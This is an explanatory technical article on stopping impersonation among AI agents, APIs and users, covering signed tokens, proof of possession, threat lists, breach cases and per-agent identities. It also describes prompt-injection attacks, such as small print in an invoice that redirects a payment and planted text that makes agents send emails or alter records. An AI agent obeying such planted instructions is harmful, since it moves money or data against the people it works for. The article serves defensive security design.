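# Preventing impersonation between AI agents, APIs and users: session-bound identities, mutual authentication and signed decision logs

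## Agents, credentials and what impersonation means

An AI agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools or services until it finishes a task. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, distinguishes agents from simple chatbots, which only produce text, because agents also take actions such as querying a database or sending an email. To take these actions, an agent has to log in to other systems, often in a person's name. A principal is any person, organisation, agent or service that others can identify and attribute actions to, and impersonation means acting under another principal's identity without that principal's authority. The main defences are session-bound identities, which expire when the agent's task ends; mutual authentication, in which both ends of a connection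 prove who they are; and signed decision logs, which record agents' decisions so that nobody can alter the record undetected.

### Paying invoice 4711

Ana is an accounts clerk. She asks an orchestrating agent, a program that splits up a job and hands out the parts, to pay invoice 4711. The orchestrator sends the scanned invoice to an invoice-reading agent, which returns the supplier, the amount and the bank account. Then the orchestrator calls the payments API, the interface other software uses to order payments, and the API reports that the payment has been sent.

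This small job contains four relations, and somebody could be lying in each of them.

Someone who finds Ana's laptop open could pose as her to the orchestrator, or Ana may be typing into a stranger's copy of the orchestrator. Between the two agents, a rogue program could respond in place of the invoice reader and return a different bank account, or pose as the orchestrator and request every invoice on file from the invoice reader.

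When the orchestrator calls the payments API, the API can judge who is calling only from the request and any credential sent with it. A credential is data that a principal presents to prove its identity or authority, such as a key, a certificate or a token. A thief with a copied credential may be able to send a request that looks exactly the same. The API can also be impersonated. A counterfeit payments API can report a payment that never happened and collect credentials from the agents that call it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a counterfeit or malicious service that takes the tokens clients send to it and uses them at other services.

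The relying service is the API, website, tool or agent that must decide whether to accept a caller's claimed identity. For the payment of invoice 4711, this is mostly the payments API, which must separately determine who sent the request, whether that sender may make payments, and on whose behalf.

Authentication establishes who is acting. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the US standards institute's digital identity guidelines, defines it as the process by which a claimant proves possession and control of something already tied to an account, such as a password or a key. Those guidelines define a "subject" as a natural person, so applying them to agents means reading them somewhat loosely. Authorisation is the decision to grant access. Delegation is acting for another principal while both identities stay visible to the relying service. Getting one of these right does not ensure the others are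 right. The invoice reader may authenticate correctly and still not be authorised to make payments, and an orchestrator allowed to make payments for Ana is not automatically allowed to make them for her manager.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and TLS

A hash function turns data of any length into a fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 beginning 185f8db3. NIST requires approved hash functions to make it infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash, or two different inputs that produce the same hash, so a hash can stand in for a document.

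A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key openly. To sign a message *m*, the owner hashes it and computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*)). Anyone with the public key can run Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*), which returns yes or no. If someone alters the message, its hash changes and Verify returns no. Creating a valid signature for the altered message requires the private key.

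By NIST's definition, a signature does not provide confidentiality or protect against replay, which means resending a captured valid message. The resent copy is still correctly signed, so it passes a signature check.

A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with a single shared key. Anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, so an outsider cannot tell from the MAC which of the two key-holders wrote the message.

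A public key is a number that doesn't show whose it is. A certificate links the key to an identifier in a statement signed by a certificate authority that the relying service already trusts. Because certificates are public, presenting one doesn't prove that the presenter is the identity it names. The presenter must also use the matching private key on fresh data.

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, authenticates the server when a connection opens. It also hides the traffic from outsiders and exposes any tampering with it. The current specification, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, published by the IETF, the internet's main standards body, always requires server authentication but makes client authentication optional. With ordinary TLS, the orchestrator can therefore establish that it has reached the real payments API, but TLS doesn't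 identify the caller to the API. The caller's identity has to be sent another way, usually in a token.

### A token that names Ana

The usual format is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, suggest pronouncing "jot". A signed JWT has three parts with full stops between them: a header that names the signing algorithm, a payload of claims, and the signature. Suppose the company's login server issues this payload (the line breaks are for display only):

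```
{"sub":"ana",
"iss":"https://login.example",
"aud":"https://payments.example",
"scope":"invoices:pay",
"exp":1796379300}
```

The claims give the subject, the issuer, the audience (the service that should accept the token), the permitted actions and the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. This token expires at 10:15 UTC on 4 December 2026. For transport, the login server encodes the payload in base64url, which uses only characters that are safe in web addresses. The encoded payload begins `eyJzdWIiOiJhbmEi`. Anyone who obtains the token can read it, because base64url does not encrypt the payload.

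Suppose the finance director is called Ann, and an attacker who has Ana's token edits it to name Ann. Changing "ana" to "ann" changes one character of the encoded text, an E to a 4, which gives `eyJzdWIiOiJhbm4i`. The altered payload still decodes, but the payments API also hashes the header and payload it received and checks the signature with the login server's public key. The hash no longer matches the one the login server signed, so the API refuses the request. The attacker cannot produce a valid signature for the altered token without the login server's private key.

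All of this depends on the API running the check and requiring the right claims. The JWT standard also allows "unsecured" tokens, which have no signature, and makes the subject, issuer, audience and expiry claims optional. An API that accepts tokens without an audience may accept one that the login server meant for a different service. The choice of algorithm also matters, because with a MAC, which the standard's worked example uses, the payments API would hold the same key as the login server and could create tokens naming Ana.

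### OAuth, and two meanings of impersonation

OAuth is the common way for a program to obtain such a token. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, still a draft in September 2026, define four roles:

- The resource owner can grant access. Here that is Ana, for the payments her job covers.
- The client is the application that wants access: the orchestrator.
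- The authorization server authenticates the owner, obtains approval and issues access tokens. That is the company's login server.
- The resource server holds whatever the token opens: the payments API.

In the usual flow, the orchestrator sends Ana's browser to the login server, where she logs in and approves the request. Her browser carries a temporary code back to the orchestrator. The orchestrator authenticates itself to the login server, exchanges the code for an access token, and presents the token to the payments API. The API validates the token and makes the payment.

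Ana's password never reaches the orchestrator. If she had typed it into the agent, the agent could have done everything her account can do, and the only way to cut it off would have been to change the password. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from NIST's cybersecurity centre, describes giving agents personal and work credentials as a practice that has quickly become common among users.

Hardt and colleagues state that OAuth is "an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol". An access token represents a permission that somebody granted to the client. It does not show that Ana is at her desk now, so a service that treats it as her login is relying on a guarantee that OAuth does not provide. OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth, adds login.

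The OAuth specifications also use the word "impersonation" for a legitimate practice. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can swap one token for another before it calls a further service. Under impersonation, the orchestrator receives a token that names only Ana, so the payments API cannot distinguish the orchestrator from her. The authorization server can limit such a token in scope or time, or to a single use. Under delegation, the orchestrator keeps its own identity and acts as Ana's representative, typically with a token that names both (an on-behalf-of token).

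Neither case is an attack, because the authorization server approved the swap. From here on, "impersonation" means the attack. The permitted kind is still a poor choice for agents, because an investigator reading a log that shows only "ana" cannot tell her own payments from the orchestrator's or a thief's. South finds that agents today are often indistinguishable from their users when they act, and argues for explicit delegation instead.

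### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

The login server's signature stops an attacker from editing Ana's token, but not from copying it and using it unchanged. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in any way that any other holder can. NIST lists configuration files, markdown files and logs as places where copies turn up.

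Proof of possession makes a token copied from a log file useless without the matching private key. In DPoP, the scheme that Fett and colleagues specify, the orchestrator holds a key pair and proves this to the login server when it asks for a token. The login server ties the token to the public key. For every later call, the orchestrator signs a new statement that contains the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The payments API checks the signature, compares the method and address with those of the request, rejects statements that are too old, and confirms that the signing key is the one tied to the token.

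DPoP's signed statement covers only two parts of the request, the method and the address (without any query part). If the orchestrator puts the amount and the bank account in the body, as payment calls normally do, the same proof would be valid for 400 euros or 40,000. DPoP relies on TLS for the integrity of the body, and TLS protects it only between the two ends of a connection.

Malicious code running inside the client can also use the key without stealing it. It can sign statements dated in the future and send them elsewhere for later use, unless the server requires each statement to include a nonce, which is an unpredictable value the server chooses.

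The OAuth 2.1 draft recommends tokens tied to a sender but does not require them. It therefore still allows bearer tokens, and anyone auditing an agent system should expect to find some.

### What agents change

Companies have run payment software on this machinery for years. But the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group, points out that older identity systems assume long-lived principals, coarse roles and a single login that holds for the whole session. An invoice reader may exist only for the minute it takes to read one invoice. If hundreds of them run in a day under one shared account, nobody can tell afterwards which one read invoice 4711. The Coalition recommends a separate identity for each running instance. NIST notes that organisations commonly deploy short-lived agents, but not all of them realise that these agents'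 credentials should be short-lived too.

Agents also start other agents. To clear a backlog, the orchestrator might launch ten more invoice readers that no administrator registered, each needing part of Ana's authority. South warns that such chains lack a clear mechanism for narrowing permissions at each step.

Speed also makes it unreliable to ask Ana to approve every step. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests and to approve them by reflex, so Ana's approval would be weak evidence that she meant it. NIST compares this problem to a known attack on two-step login, in which the attacker sends approval prompts until the victim gives in and taps yes.

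The hardest change is probably in where instructions come from. Ordinary software acts on button clicks and form fields, but an agent has to work out what to do from emails, scans and documents. Anyone who writes one of these writes part of the agent's input. The Coalition for Secure AI describes one failure scenario involving an invoice agent with broad access to financial systems. An attacker plants text that the agent treats as an instruction (a prompt injection), and the agent alters supplier records and starts fraudulent payments.

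A hijacked agent is a genuine agent with valid credentials that follows an attacker's instructions. Suppose invoice 4711 contains an instruction in small print for the software reading it to use a new bank account, and the orchestrator complies. The token is Ana's, its signature verifies, and the proof of possession is seconds old, so the payments API accepts the request and the money goes to the attacker.

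## Listing how an identity can be forged, stolen or borrowed

The attack in the small print of invoice 4711 passes every credential check that the payments API makes. A security team that thinks only about logins and tokens would miss it, and would probably build no defence against it. Teams usually catch such gaps through threat modelling, which means writing down what the system does and how somebody could abuse it before choosing defences. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a security non-profit, takes four questions for this from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what is the team working on, what can go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did it do a good enough job?

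To find where impersonation is possible, it helps to draw every connection in Ana's job and label each end with the identity it claims. Next to each claim, the team writes the evidence on which the other end accepts it. Ana's claim to the orchestrator rests on a login that may be hours old, and the invoice reader's claim might rest only on an address in a configuration file. The drawing also includes the login server, because the payments API relies on its signature, and the supplier, which never logs in but whose invoice provides the bank account number.

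### Threat T9 and its six scenarios

In OWASP's list of threats to agents (T1 to T17), T9, "Identity Spoofing & Impersonation", covers attackers who exploit authentication mechanisms to impersonate agents or users and take unauthorised actions. Version 1.1, from December 2025, includes the theft or misuse of a formal, long-lasting agent identity, such as the Entra Agent ID that Microsoft's directory service issues. A thief with the agent's identity can call APIs directly, bypassing anything the agent was built to refuse in conversation.

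The guide illustrates T9 with six scenarios:

1. An attacker plants instructions in text that an email-sending agent will read, and the agent sends malicious emails in its user's name.
2. An attacker compromises an HR onboarding agent and uses its permissions to create fraudulent accounts. Creating accounts is the agent's normal work, so nothing looks odd.
3. A rogue agent copies the style and decisions of a legitimate one and gains access as a trusted part of the system.
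4. A malicious agent changes its identity to suit the login of each platform it visits. This scenario also covers permissions that rogue agents inherit by accident in tools such as GitHub, where programmers store code.
5. An attacker exploits weak authentication to do something sensitive as another user, who then gets the blame.
6. An attacker finds an agent's long-lived API token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it across the company's services until someone revokes or replaces it.

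OWASP doesn't estimate how often any of these six happens. They are also different kinds of problem. In the first, the genuine agent does the damage with its own credentials, so a stronger login for the agent would not prevent it. In the sixth, the agent may not even be running.

The OWASP guide also covers some impersonation outside T9. T13, on rogue agents, includes one that poses as a financial approval agent, and T15, on the manipulation of people, includes an assistant that replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. These scenarios are the closest to Ana's job, and a team that looked up only T9 would miss both.

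Sorting attacks by what the attacker needs is more useful for choosing defences. An attacker may need only a name to claim, or may need a stolen credential, a relying service that checks badly, or a genuine agent they can mislead. A single attack may use several of these in turn.

### A claimed name

The easiest attack is to give a false name to a service that doesn't check it. For example, a program calls itself "invoice-reader", and the orchestrator sends it the scans. According to the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026), most agent deployments today rely on makeshift arrangements such as manually managed access lists and unsigned credentials, which anyone can forge. The Foundation warns that these may work on a small scale but fail once agents operate across several organisations, and that systems then default to allowing everything.

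Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that went viral in early 2026, accepted the claim "I am an AI agent" without checking it. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz, who wrote that the site had no mechanism to verify whether an "agent" was an AI or a human with a script. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that 17,000 people were behind the network and its 1.5 million API keys, or about 88 keys per person. The claim is hard to check because a person can hold a key as easily as a program can, so a key shows only that the same account is posting again.

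A system can defend against a bare claim of identity by demanding evidence that an impostor would struggle to produce, such as a signature made with a private key. Familiar behaviour is weak evidence because the rogue agent in OWASP's third scenario can imitate it.

### A stolen credential

On Moltbook, strangers could also copy the evidence that identified an agent. Wiz found that anyone could read and change all of the site's data, including the 1.5 million API keys that served as the agents' login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages to each other. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails* points out that the tokens would have let anyone impersonate any agent on the site. Some of the messages contained plain-text keys for OpenAI's services, so the exposure extended to accounts outside Moltbook.

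The missing check was row-level security, a database setting that limits which records each user can see or change. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a hosted database service. Business Today (2026) explains that Supabase is designed so that some keys can be public. A visitor can find such a key in the website's code, which is safe only if the site's owner has turned on row-level security, and Moltbook had not.

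Short-lived tokens would not have helped much while the database stayed open, because a thief could have come back for the new ones. Storing only a hash of each token would have done more. The site could hash the token an agent presented and compare it with the stored hash, but a thief who read the database would find only hashes, which the site would not accept as tokens. Hashing fails against an attacker who can write to the database, since he can store the hash of his own token under another agent's name. An attacker with write access may not even need a token. Neowin reports that after a first fix Wiz could still alter existing posts, which means changing what an agent appears to have said without logging in as it.

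A thief can also hijack a session by taking over a login that is already open, or steal tokens, as happened in 2025 with tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot. In each case the relying service receives a valid credential from the wrong party, and if the credential is a bearer token, the service cannot detect the substitution.

### A relying service that checks badly

Sometimes the attacker needs no credential because the relying service makes a mistake, such as accepting unsigned tokens or tokens meant for another service. ServiceNow, whose platform companies use for internal work such as IT requests, also made a mistake that removed the need for a credential.

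The flaw, CVE-2025-12420, affected ServiceNow's Now Assist AI Agents and its Virtual Agent API, the platform's interface for chatbots. The Hacker News (2026) gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and quotes ServiceNow's advisory, which warned that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. Dimitrov (2026), in *CVE-2025-12420 (“BodySnatcher”)*, writes that an attacker "may only need a target user's email address", depending on how the customer had configured the platform and what the target was allowed to do. People share their email addresses widely, so an attacker could easily find one.

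The abused identity belonged to a human user, and the platform did not check that the caller controlled the account behind the address. In a notice, the UAE Cyber Security Council attributes the flaw to faulty authentication and account-linking logic. Account linking is the step at which a platform matches a visitor from an outside channel to one of its registered users. The Council adds that an attacker could potentially bypass multi-factor authentication and single sign-on. An auditor's checklist would have shown both controls switched on, but they protected only the usual login route, and the attacker could use a different one.

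A second weakness, excess privilege, made the first one worse. ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", according to the flaw's entry in the US vulnerability database (NIST, 2026). An impostor who reached the agents could run workflows with more privileges than the task required. Dimitrov mentions the creation of new privileged accounts as one possible result. The attacker would control such an account, and fixing the original flaw would not remove it.

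*CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, notes that ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts in October 2025 and supplied updates to customers that run their own. The public entry followed on 12 January 2026. A customer that installed the update late should also check the accounts its agents created in the meantime.

### A genuine agent that can be misled

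An attacker who hijacks an agent can borrow its authority without a false identity or the agent's credentials. In one of OWASP's examples, planted text causes an office assistant to corrupt a company's customer records while acting under the user's identity. OWASP connects this to the "confused deputy", an agent that the person instructing it can trick into using privileges that person lacks.

The largest theft in which a company's own AI tool played a part was at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost about $6.3 billion in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and who he worked with. In September,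 they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and posed as a project director at a fictitious company. After several interviews, they asked him to download a coding test, which contained malware.

On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the wallet-signing service, which authorises transfers. They took 233.46 million XRP from five wallets within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies.

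The attackers abused several identities, and different checks were missing. They acted as Binance's engineers, first through the engineers' computers and then with stolen credentials. The AI tool was genuine, but Constantin's account leaves open whether the attackers fed it misleading text or gave it orders from an engineer's computer. In the second case, the tool would have been working as intended for what looked like its usual user. Either way, nothing stopped it from helping someone on one engineer's computer reach two colleagues' machines.

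The signing service probably produced valid signatures for unauthorised withdrawals. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. According to the update, the attacker submitted the withdrawals through a service accessed from a compromised laptop. If so, storing the signing key more securely would not have prevented the theft, but separately checking each withdrawal against a customer's actual request might have.

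Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element in the hack. The other steps on his list are familiar: a tampered package manager, a bogus recruiter, a file containing malware, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. He said none of these needed an AI model. Segal was commenting from outside, but his list fits the published timeline, and most of it belongs under stolen credentials.

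He also suggests running unvetted code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards, and never on a work computer. He points out that an engineer who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it reveals that he was looking for another job. A threat list should therefore record who would report each attack and what might keep them from doing so. Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials after the theft, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. The reset in June shows the limit of that remedy, which could not take back what the attackers had learned.

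### The threat list for invoice 4711

The team can now go through each claim in the drawing of Ana's job and ask what an attacker would need to make it falsely. Writing down a defence that would fail also helps, because a team can easily overestimate what a control stops.

| Asset | Attack | Defence that would stop it | Defence that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's open session with the orchestrator | Someone at her unlocked laptop asks for a payment | A fresh login, with a factor that is not on the laptop, before each payment | Signed tokens: the login server would issue a genuine one |
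| The invoice reader's place in the workflow | A rogue program claims its name and returns a false bank account | Mutual authentication between the two agents | Encryption alone: it would protect the conversation with the rogue program |
| The orchestrator's access token | A thief copies it from a log file | Proof of possession, with the private key stored elsewhere | The login server's signature: the copy carries it too |
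| Tokens that the orchestrator sends out | A counterfeit payments API collects them | Checking the API's certificate before sending anything | A ten-minute expiry: the thief can use the token at once |
| Ana's account at the payments API | A stranger puts her email address in a request, and the API accepts it as proof | Requiring a valid token on every route into the API | Two-step login on the main route: the stranger never takes it |
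| The supplier's bank account number | Small print in the invoice directs the orchestrator to a new account | Paying only to the account on file, and confirming any change with the supplier by a known phone number | Mutual authentication or proof of possession: every credential is genuine |
| The service that releases payments | Malware on an engineer's computer submits orders with stolen credentials | A separate system that matches each order to an approved invoice | Locking away the signing key: the service would still sign |
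| The record of who paid | An administrator changes "orchestrator" to "Ana" | A signed decision log, with copies that the administrator cannot reach | Encrypting the log: the administrator may hold the key |

The same control can work in one row and fail in another. Proof of possession stops the thief with the log file but doesn't stop the attack through the small print, so having it doesn't establish that Ana's payments are safe.

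The table also lists each attack separately, although one attack can lead to another. At Binance, the attackers used what they had gained from one engineer to approach the next. For each row, the team should ask what the attacker would hold afterwards and which other attacks in the table that would make possible. A stolen invoice-reader key is more serious than it looks, because the reader supplies the bank account for every payment.

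Some defences lie outside the login system. Phoning the supplier is slow and old-fashioned, but it may well be the strongest control in the table against a false bank account, because it does not depend on anything the orchestrator has read.

### Playbook 4

OWASP collects its recommended defences in six playbooks. The fourth, on authentication, identity and privilege controls, is the one aimed at impersonation. It has three groups of measures.

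The "proactive" measures aim to keep impostors out. Agents should prove their identities cryptographically and authenticate each other when they communicate. Each agent should have only the permissions its role requires. Powerful agent accounts should use multi-factor authentication, long sessions should require repeated authentication, and credentials should expire quickly. One agent should not pass privileges to another unless a predefined workflow allows it.

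The playbook's "reactive" measures limit what an impostor can gain. Elevated permissions should expire automatically after an approved time, and a second agent or a person should confirm high-risk changes to authentication. The playbook also recommends watching for agents that acquire roles outside their usual work.

The "detective" group compares an agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour to detect unusual logins, repeated failures and privileged actions outside its normal scope. Version 1.1 also recommends looking for chains of tool calls that spread from agent to agent, and isolating agents that produce suspicious traffic.

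The list is sensible, but OWASP does not report how many attacks each control stops, how many false alarms the monitoring raises, or which control a small team should build first. Some controls are also harder to apply to software than to people. Ana's second factor can be a phone in her pocket, but if an agent keeps both of its factors on one server, anyone who breaks into the server gets both. An agent that reauthenticates automatically every few minutes will also do so for an intruder. A second agent is a weak check on the first if both read the same doctored invoice.

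Playbook 4 would have helped more in some of the three incidents than in others. Its cryptographic identity checks and narrower permissions address what went wrong at ServiceNow. Its most relevant measure for Moltbook is short-lived credentials, but the main problem there was an open database, and the playbook has no item on where to store credentials. The second approval it recommends is for changes to authentication, so it would not apply to an ordinary payment like Ana's. Playbook 3, on tool use, covers such payments because it calls for explicit user approval when an agent's action involves financial functions.

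A team can make some of the missing measurements itself by building a test copy of the workflow with a dummy payments API, staging each attack in the table, and recording which control stopped it, how long that took and whether anyone noticed. The team can answer the fourth question if the orchestrator pays the account in the small print and no dashboard shows a problem.

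## Giving each agent its own identity, tied to a session

The threat list for invoice 4711 includes a rogue program that calls itself "invoice-reader" and returns a false bank account. The orchestrator can reject the impostor only if the real invoice reader has an identity that it can prove and the impostor can't.

Many agents have no such identity. They use a person's login, an account shared with other software, or an API key, which is a long string that a service issues once and accepts until someone cancels it. NIST's *Back to the Future* criticised these practices in August 2026. An API key works for whoever holds it, like a bearer token, and it tends to open the whole API, so a company can't limit an agent to reading invoices. NIST considers shared credentials a particular problem for financial transactions, where a company may have to prove later who ordered a payment. Running an agent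 on an employee's computer under the employee's own account also makes it hard to prove who ordered an action, and hard to keep a central register of agents.

Static API keys are common. IAMDevBox, a website on identity management, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call outside tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on static API keys and 8.5% used OAuth. The analysis counted published code and gave each server equal weight regardless of use, so the share of real traffic that depends on static keys could be higher or lower.

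In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed building example systems from commercial products and publishing a practice guide. The NIST project covers agents inside an organisation but not those from untrusted outside sources. Booth, Fisher and colleagues also asked the public two questions that anyone issuing identities has to settle first: whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether it should depend on particular hardware or software. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series that began with *Back to the Future*.

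### What counts as the same agent

Suppose the company starts a new invoice reader for every invoice and reads 300 invoices a day. On Wednesday morning it switches to a newer language model, and on Thursday morning somebody adds a sentence to the prompt. How many invoice readers worked there from Monday to Friday?

There was one agent if identity is defined by the program code alone, two if it is defined by the code and the model, and three if the prompt is also included. If each running instance has its own identity, there were 1,500.

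A single identity shared by all runs is the easiest to administer, but an investigator can't use it to tell which run read invoice 4711. An identity for each instance solves this, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends it, but it doesn't by itself show that run 900 used a newer model than run 500. The task alone is a poor identity because the orchestrator and the invoice reader both work on invoice 4711 and would have the same name. It is probably most practical to identify each instance and record its code version, model, prompt version and task as attributes.

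Someone also has to be responsible for 1,500 identities that each exist for a minute. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, argues that organisations treat agents as human users, shared service accounts or simple background programs, and that each agent should instead have its own verifiable identity tied to an accountable owner. For the invoice reader, the owner might be the head of accounts. The register entry that names the owner remains after each instance ends.

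*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) instead makes the agent's definition its identity. A small library inside the client software hashes the agent's prompt, tools and configuration, and the token carries the resulting checksum. If an attacker rewrites the invoice reader's prompt or adds a tool that sends email, the checksum no longer matches the registered one. Each agent also gets its own key, because developers often run several agents inside one process, where the operating system cannot tell them apart. A Python prototype blocked replayed tokens, impersonation, requests beyond an agent's scope and some routes for prompt injection, and added less than a millisecond of delay. These results show that the checks work on the attacks they were built for, but they don't include a success rate against an attacker who knows the design.

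A checksum changes whether an edit is harmless or harmful. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt creates a new agent, and every relying service will refuse it until someone registers the new checksum. Teams that edit prompts several times a day will be tempted to register new checksums automatically, which would also register an attacker's edit. The checksum also misses some changes that matter. A model provider can update a hosted model under the same name, which leaves the configuration file and its checksum unchanged. The checksum also doesn't cover the small print on invoice 4711, because it reaches the agent as data after the library has computed the checksum.

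### Assigning an identifier

An agent's identifier has to be unique, and other systems have to be able to read it. The most developed proposal for agents comes from Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. They treat an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running piece of software, and reuse existing standards instead of inventing new ones. Their model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), is a stack in which each layer depends on those below it:

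- At the bottom is the identifier, the agent's name.
- The credentials above it let the agent prove that the name belongs to it.
- Provisioning covers how the agent gets its credentials and renews them.
- Authentication and authorisation use those credentials to decide who is calling and what the caller may do.
- Monitoring sits on top, and policy and compliance run alongside the whole stack.

AIMS is a model, not a product, and one company might spread its layers over five different systems. By 9 September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, but the IETF hasn't approved it as a standard, and the details may still change.

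The group is called WIMSE, for Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments. A WIMSE identifier is a web-style address that names one workload within a trust domain, roughly the set of systems that rely on the same issuer. The version in widest use comes from SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, and has the form `spiffe://<trust-domain>/<path>`. The orchestrator that handles Ana's request could be

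`spiffe://company.example/orchestrator/b81f`

Under AIMS, every agent has exactly one such identifier, which stays the same for the life of the identity. Permissions and audit records both refer to it, so if an agent could change its identifier partway through a job, the audit records for that job would be split between two identifiers.

The last part of the path, `b81f`, is deliberately meaningless, unlike a name such as `ana-4711`, because identifiers end up in the logs of every service the agent calls, including other companies' services. Reusing an identifier is even worse than using a meaningful one. If the company gives `b81f` to a new orchestrator next month, that orchestrator inherits any permission that somebody forgot to delete, and an investigator may blame it for last month's payments. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to platforms that run many agents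 for each customer, and requires identifiers to be opaque and never reassigned. The platform signs a statement for each agent, which the agent exchanges for an access token. The login server that protects the payments API only has to be set up once to trust the platform's issuer, so nobody has to register thousands of short-lived agents by hand.

### Checking the environment and issuing the first credential

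An identifier alone doesn't prove who an agent is. A new agent needs a credential for that, but it starts with nothing that proves it should get one. Many teams solve this by putting a password in a configuration file, which brings back the static key they wanted to get rid of.

The way out is to have the platform vouch for the new agent. Kasselman and colleagues call this posture assessment: before issuing anything, the provisioning system examines the agent's software and the machine, container or cloud account in which it runs. SPIRE, an open-source program that issues SPIFFE identities, does it roughly like this:

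1. An administrator registers a rule, for example that a process started from the approved invoice-reader image under a certain system account may have a certain identifier.
2. The new invoice reader connects to a SPIRE helper program on the same machine. It presents no password.
3. The helper asks the operating system which process opened the connection, and looks up its account and software image.
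4. If these match the rule, the helper generates a key pair, and a central server signs a credential that ties the public key to the identifier.
5. The helper hands the credential and the private key to the invoice reader.

The rogue program fails at step 3 because calling itself "invoice-reader" doesn't change what the operating system reports about it. But an attacker who controls the operating system can make it report anything, and an administrator can defeat the check by registering a false rule. Riskier deployments can require several independent signals, including evidence from the hardware. The check also covers the software only when the identity is issued. It can't detect that an invoice reader is about to follow malicious instructions in an invoice's small print, because the software image is the same either way.

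An auditor should look closely at the rule in step 1, because SPIRE gives every process that matches a rule the same identifier. A hundred invoice readers under one rule look identical in the logs, so a company can use SPIFFE everywhere and still be unable to find out which run read invoice 4711. To give each run its own identity, whatever launches the agents has to register a separate rule for each run.

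The type of credential also matters, and SPIFFE has three. The first is a certificate, which suits connections where both sides authenticate through TLS. The second, the workload identity token, contains the agent's public key, and the agent must sign with the matching private key each time it uses the token. The third is a plain JWT, and Kasselman and colleagues note that it is a bearer credential.

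### Binding the credential to one task

For a session-bound identity, the orchestrator gets a new key pair when Ana's request arrives and deletes the private key when the job is done. The login server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the access token. A simplified payload could look like this (a real one for this payment would also name Ana):

```
{"sub":"spiffe://company.example/orchestrator/b81f",
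"aud":"https://payments.example",
"exp":1796378700,
"cnf":{"jkt":"0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I"}}
```

The `cnf` claim, short for "confirmation", specifies which key the caller must hold. The 43 characters after `jkt` are the SHA-256 hash of a public key, here the example key from the DPoP standard. When the orchestrator sends its public key and signed DPoP statement, the payments API hashes the key and compares the result with `jkt`. A thief who has only the token could generate a new key pair, but the public key's hash wouldn't match, and he can't edit `jkt` without invalidating the login server's signature.

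A new key for every task also isolates tasks from each other. The orchestrator run that pays invoice 4711 cannot use a token issued to the run that pays 4712, so an attacker who takes over the first run through the invoice's small print doesn't get the credentials of the second. This holds only if the runs are separate. If one process handles 200 invoices and keeps 200 private keys in its memory, someone who breaks into the process gets all 200 keys.

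### Keeping credentials away from the model

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, and only the program needs the credentials. The model produces text such as "pay this supplier 400 euros", and the program turns it into an API call, attaches the token and signs the request. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model have no access to the agent's credentials, or to any others it might need for tools and services. A model that has never received a key can't be tricked into revealing it, but text it reads, such as small print, can still lead it to request a payment that the program will then sign.

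In practice, credentials reach the model in unintended ways. A developer may paste an API key into the prompt because it is quick. When a call fails, the program may pass the model an error message containing the full request, including the token, so that the model can try again. An agent that can run terminal commands can also read the files where other programs keep their keys. This is one reason NIST recommends running local agents in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the machine.

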